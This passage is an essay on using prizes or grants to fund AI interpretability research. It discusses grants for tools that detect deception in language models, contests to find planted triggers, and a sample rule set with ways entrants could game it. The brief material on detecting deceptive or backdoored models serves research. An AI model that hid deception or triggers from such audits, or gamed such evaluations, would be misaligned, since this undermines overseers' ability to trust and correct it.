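The US government has so far chosen to fund research projects rather than a prize. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a programme that the Pentagon's research agency runs with two civilian bodies. It invites university-led teams to work on five interpretability challenges, one of which is to let operators accurately predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. The document sets no pass mark, and DARPA plans to update it every six months. A sponsor can't easily change a prize's target in this way, because entrants may already have spent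 money on the old one.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked for steady funding, dedicated computers and a group to set standards, but did not mention prizes. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offers grants of $300,000 to $1 million for tools that detect or correct deception in language models. It wants these tools to outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. This condition is clearer than Martian's, even though the grants are paid before the work is done. Schmidt Sciences has also described a blinded competition in which one group of teams would have to uncover deceptive behaviours they didn't know about in advance.

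### When a prize beats a grant

A prize has an advantage over a grant when a sponsor knows what result it wants but not who can achieve it. Researchers often know more about their own chances than they can prove in an application. A prize lets them act on that knowledge, because only people who expect to win will spend their own time and money on an entry.

Suppose five teams each have an idea that would cost $200,000 to try. One team has an 80% chance of success and the others have 5% each. The teams know these odds, but the sponsor doesn't.

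| | Average cost to the sponsor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to one team at random | $200,000 | 20% |
| Grants to all five | $1,000,000 | 84% |
| Prize of $300,000 | $240,000 | 80% |

The prize works because the strong team can expect to win $240,000 (80% of $300,000), which is more than it spends. A weak team can expect at most $15,000, so it stays away. If all five teams had the same chance, a prize that attracted them all would have to cover all their costs on average, and the sponsor would save nothing compared with grants.

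In this example, the strong team also has a 20% chance of losing $200,000, which a university group or a single researcher may not be able to afford. Delaney therefore suggests combining prizes with grants, as Martian does.

Delaney also argues that sponsors gain by paying later. If they can invest the money at a high return in the meantime, a given sum might pay for more than twice as much. A reader pointed out that sponsors gain only if they expect better returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year.

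A prize is the better choice if a judge can check the result, nobody knows the best way to get it, and capable entrants can afford to try. Interpretability meets some of these conditions better than others.

#### Checking the result

The Vesuvius Challenge was a contest to use AI to read ancient scrolls charred by the eruption of Mount Vesuvius. Quach (2024), in *Communicate with animals, win millions*, reported that a team of three won its $700,000 grand prize. Youssef Nader, a PhD student on the team, said that none of them knew any Greek. A sponsor choosing whom to fund might easily have passed them over. But a scholar who knows Greek can check their result by seeing whether the recovered letters form sensible sentences, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

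Quach also described a contest with the opposite problem. The financier Jeremy Coller offered $10 million for two-way communication with animals, but the scientist chairing the competition said it would be very difficult to show that anyone had succeeded. The chair was still working on the rules after the announcement.

The answer to a contest to find a planted trigger is easy to recognise once someone has it, as with a prize for reading a scroll. Delaney cites Jane Street's contest, which had $50,000 in prizes, as an example of a problem that suits a prize. If the task is to explain how a model does something that nobody planted, the sponsor first has to decide what counts as success, as with a prize for talking to animals.

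#### Not knowing the route

Interpretability meets this condition. Researchers disagree about whether to describe a network by its neurons, its features or something else, and Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority only a few years after they became popular. Delaney warns that a prize for a particular approach could be much less relevant within a year. The Institute for Progress's proposal has this weakness, because its separate prizes for finding circuits and visualising concepts would tie the money to today's methods. The institute says that prizes work best where a sponsor can specify a clear goal. A prize for correct predictions about a network would let entrants choose how to make them.

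#### Bearing the cost

Anyone with an ordinary computer can study GPT-2 small, but few people can experiment with a model of 671 billion parameters, as entrants in Jane Street's contest found. Sponsors can help by providing computing power. Entrants in AIMO, a contest to test whether interpretability methods can be used to determine if a model solves maths problems robustly, can apply for time on powerful chips.

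Prize money doesn't give researchers access to closed models. Bau and colleagues complained that most large American developers don't let outsiders see their models' internal calculations. They proposed a system that would let researchers run experiments inside a model without being able to copy its weights. The companies' employees have access, but Delaney expects them to care less about cash prizes than academics and independent researchers do.

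Prizes also discourage researchers from sharing what they find, as ARC's contest showed, and several teams may pay to repeat the same failed experiment. Delaney suggests smaller interim prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish them.

### Whether a bigger prize would help

Rethink Priorities estimated how much research a very large prize would attract. It started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems, and guessed that mathematicians had spent about 7 million hours on those problems in 20 years. Its middle estimate was that a prize for AI alignment would attract one fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research. If a $100 million prize attracted as much work, the cost would fall to about $570 per hour.

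These figures are very rough, because the author had no experience with prizes and spent about 16 hours on the study. Hours of human work are also a less useful measure now that entrants use AI for so much of the research. But the comparison between the two sums still makes sense. A prize ten times larger is worthwhile only if it attracts much more or much better work, and Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between a prize's size and how much attention it gets.

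In a reply to Delaney's post, a commenter called Austin went further and said a big pot of money isn't very important. Austin thought prize organisers should focus more on finding entrants, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback, and cited a blog's book review contest as better at finding talent than some essay prizes with very large awards. For interpretability, the importance of prize size probably depends on the task. A $10,000 award may be enough for a clear article, but it would not cover the computing bill for experiments on a large model.

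### An illustrative set of rules

The rules below illustrate one way a judge could test whether an entry "explains a model's top behaviours". No sponsor has adopted them, and the numbers are arbitrary.

1. The sponsor names one file of weights, for an open model with about 30 billion parameters.
2. Each team submits one tool. The sponsor then draws 300 passages of real text at random, and the tool has to explain the model's next token in each passage and in close variants of it.
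3. A separate AI model, the reader, sees only the tool's explanation. It predicts the network's top token after each of 100 interventions, such as switching off a pair of neurons or patching in an activation from another text. The sponsor chooses the interventions after entries close.
4. For a passage to count as explained, the reader must make no more than half as many errors as a black-box rival. The rival can prompt the model freely and study the results of practice interventions, but it can't see the weights or activations.
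5. An explanation can have at most 2,000 words, including any definitions it relies on.

A tool wins if it explains at least 270 of the 300 passages.

The first rule gives teams a reason to spend a year studying that one file by hand and to store their notes in the tool. That isn't cheating if the sponsor only wants an explanation of this model. If the sponsor wants a tool that works on other models, it can test the finalists on a second model that it kept secret until entries closed.

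The K Prize, a contest for AI models that write code, already uses the order in the second rule. Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, reported that the contest's organisers would create the test only after teams had submitted their models, so that the answers couldn't be in the training data. A tool could still send the passages to a team of experts over the internet. AIMO prevents this by running entries on its own servers with no outside connection.

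A team could also try to win by luck. Suppose its tool explains 88% of passages on average, just under the pass mark. It would still have about a 16% chance of explaining the 270 out of 300 needed to pass. If the team entered 20 slightly different versions under different names, and the sponsor drew new passages for each, the chance that at least one would pass is about 97%. The sponsor can block this by checking identities and testing every entry on the same passages, so that the versions tend to pass or fail together.

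The third rule has a loophole because most interventions do very little. If 95 out of 100 leave the top token unchanged, a reader that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time without any explanation. The sponsor should therefore choose interventions so that about half of them change the token. A reader with no network to run makes the predictions, because a tool that made its own could run the network with each intervention and copy the result. Including text in an explanation to flatter or mislead the reader gains nothing, since a program compares the predictions with what the network did.

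Entrants can't alter the black-box rival, but they all benefit if it is weak, as does a sponsor who wants to announce a winner. One solution is to set aside part of the money for people who improve the rival, and to pay them for reducing the number of passages that entrants explain, so that they have a reason not to hold back. Beating the rival might well be the hardest requirement to meet, given how well tools that relied only on conversation with the model did in AuditBench.

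Without the fifth rule, a tool could list the result of every intervention it had tried. Even a 2,000-word text has room for many results, since it holds about 12,000 characters, or 96,000 bits at 8 bits each, and 10,000 yes-or-no results need only 10,000 bits. The sponsor can make such a list useless by choosing interventions from a much larger pool. Storing one bit for every pair of neurons in Qwen3-32B, for example, would take roughly 160 gigabytes. A short text that predicted what most of those pairs do would be the kind of explanation the sponsor wants.

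Teams might also use a private shorthand that an AI reader can follow but people can't. To prevent this, the sponsor could have people answer a sample of the same questions from the same text, and require their answers to be nearly as good as the AI reader's.

The length limit could also exclude honest entries. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Labelling each one in eight words would take 2,056 words, which is already over the limit and leaves out how the neurons affect one another.
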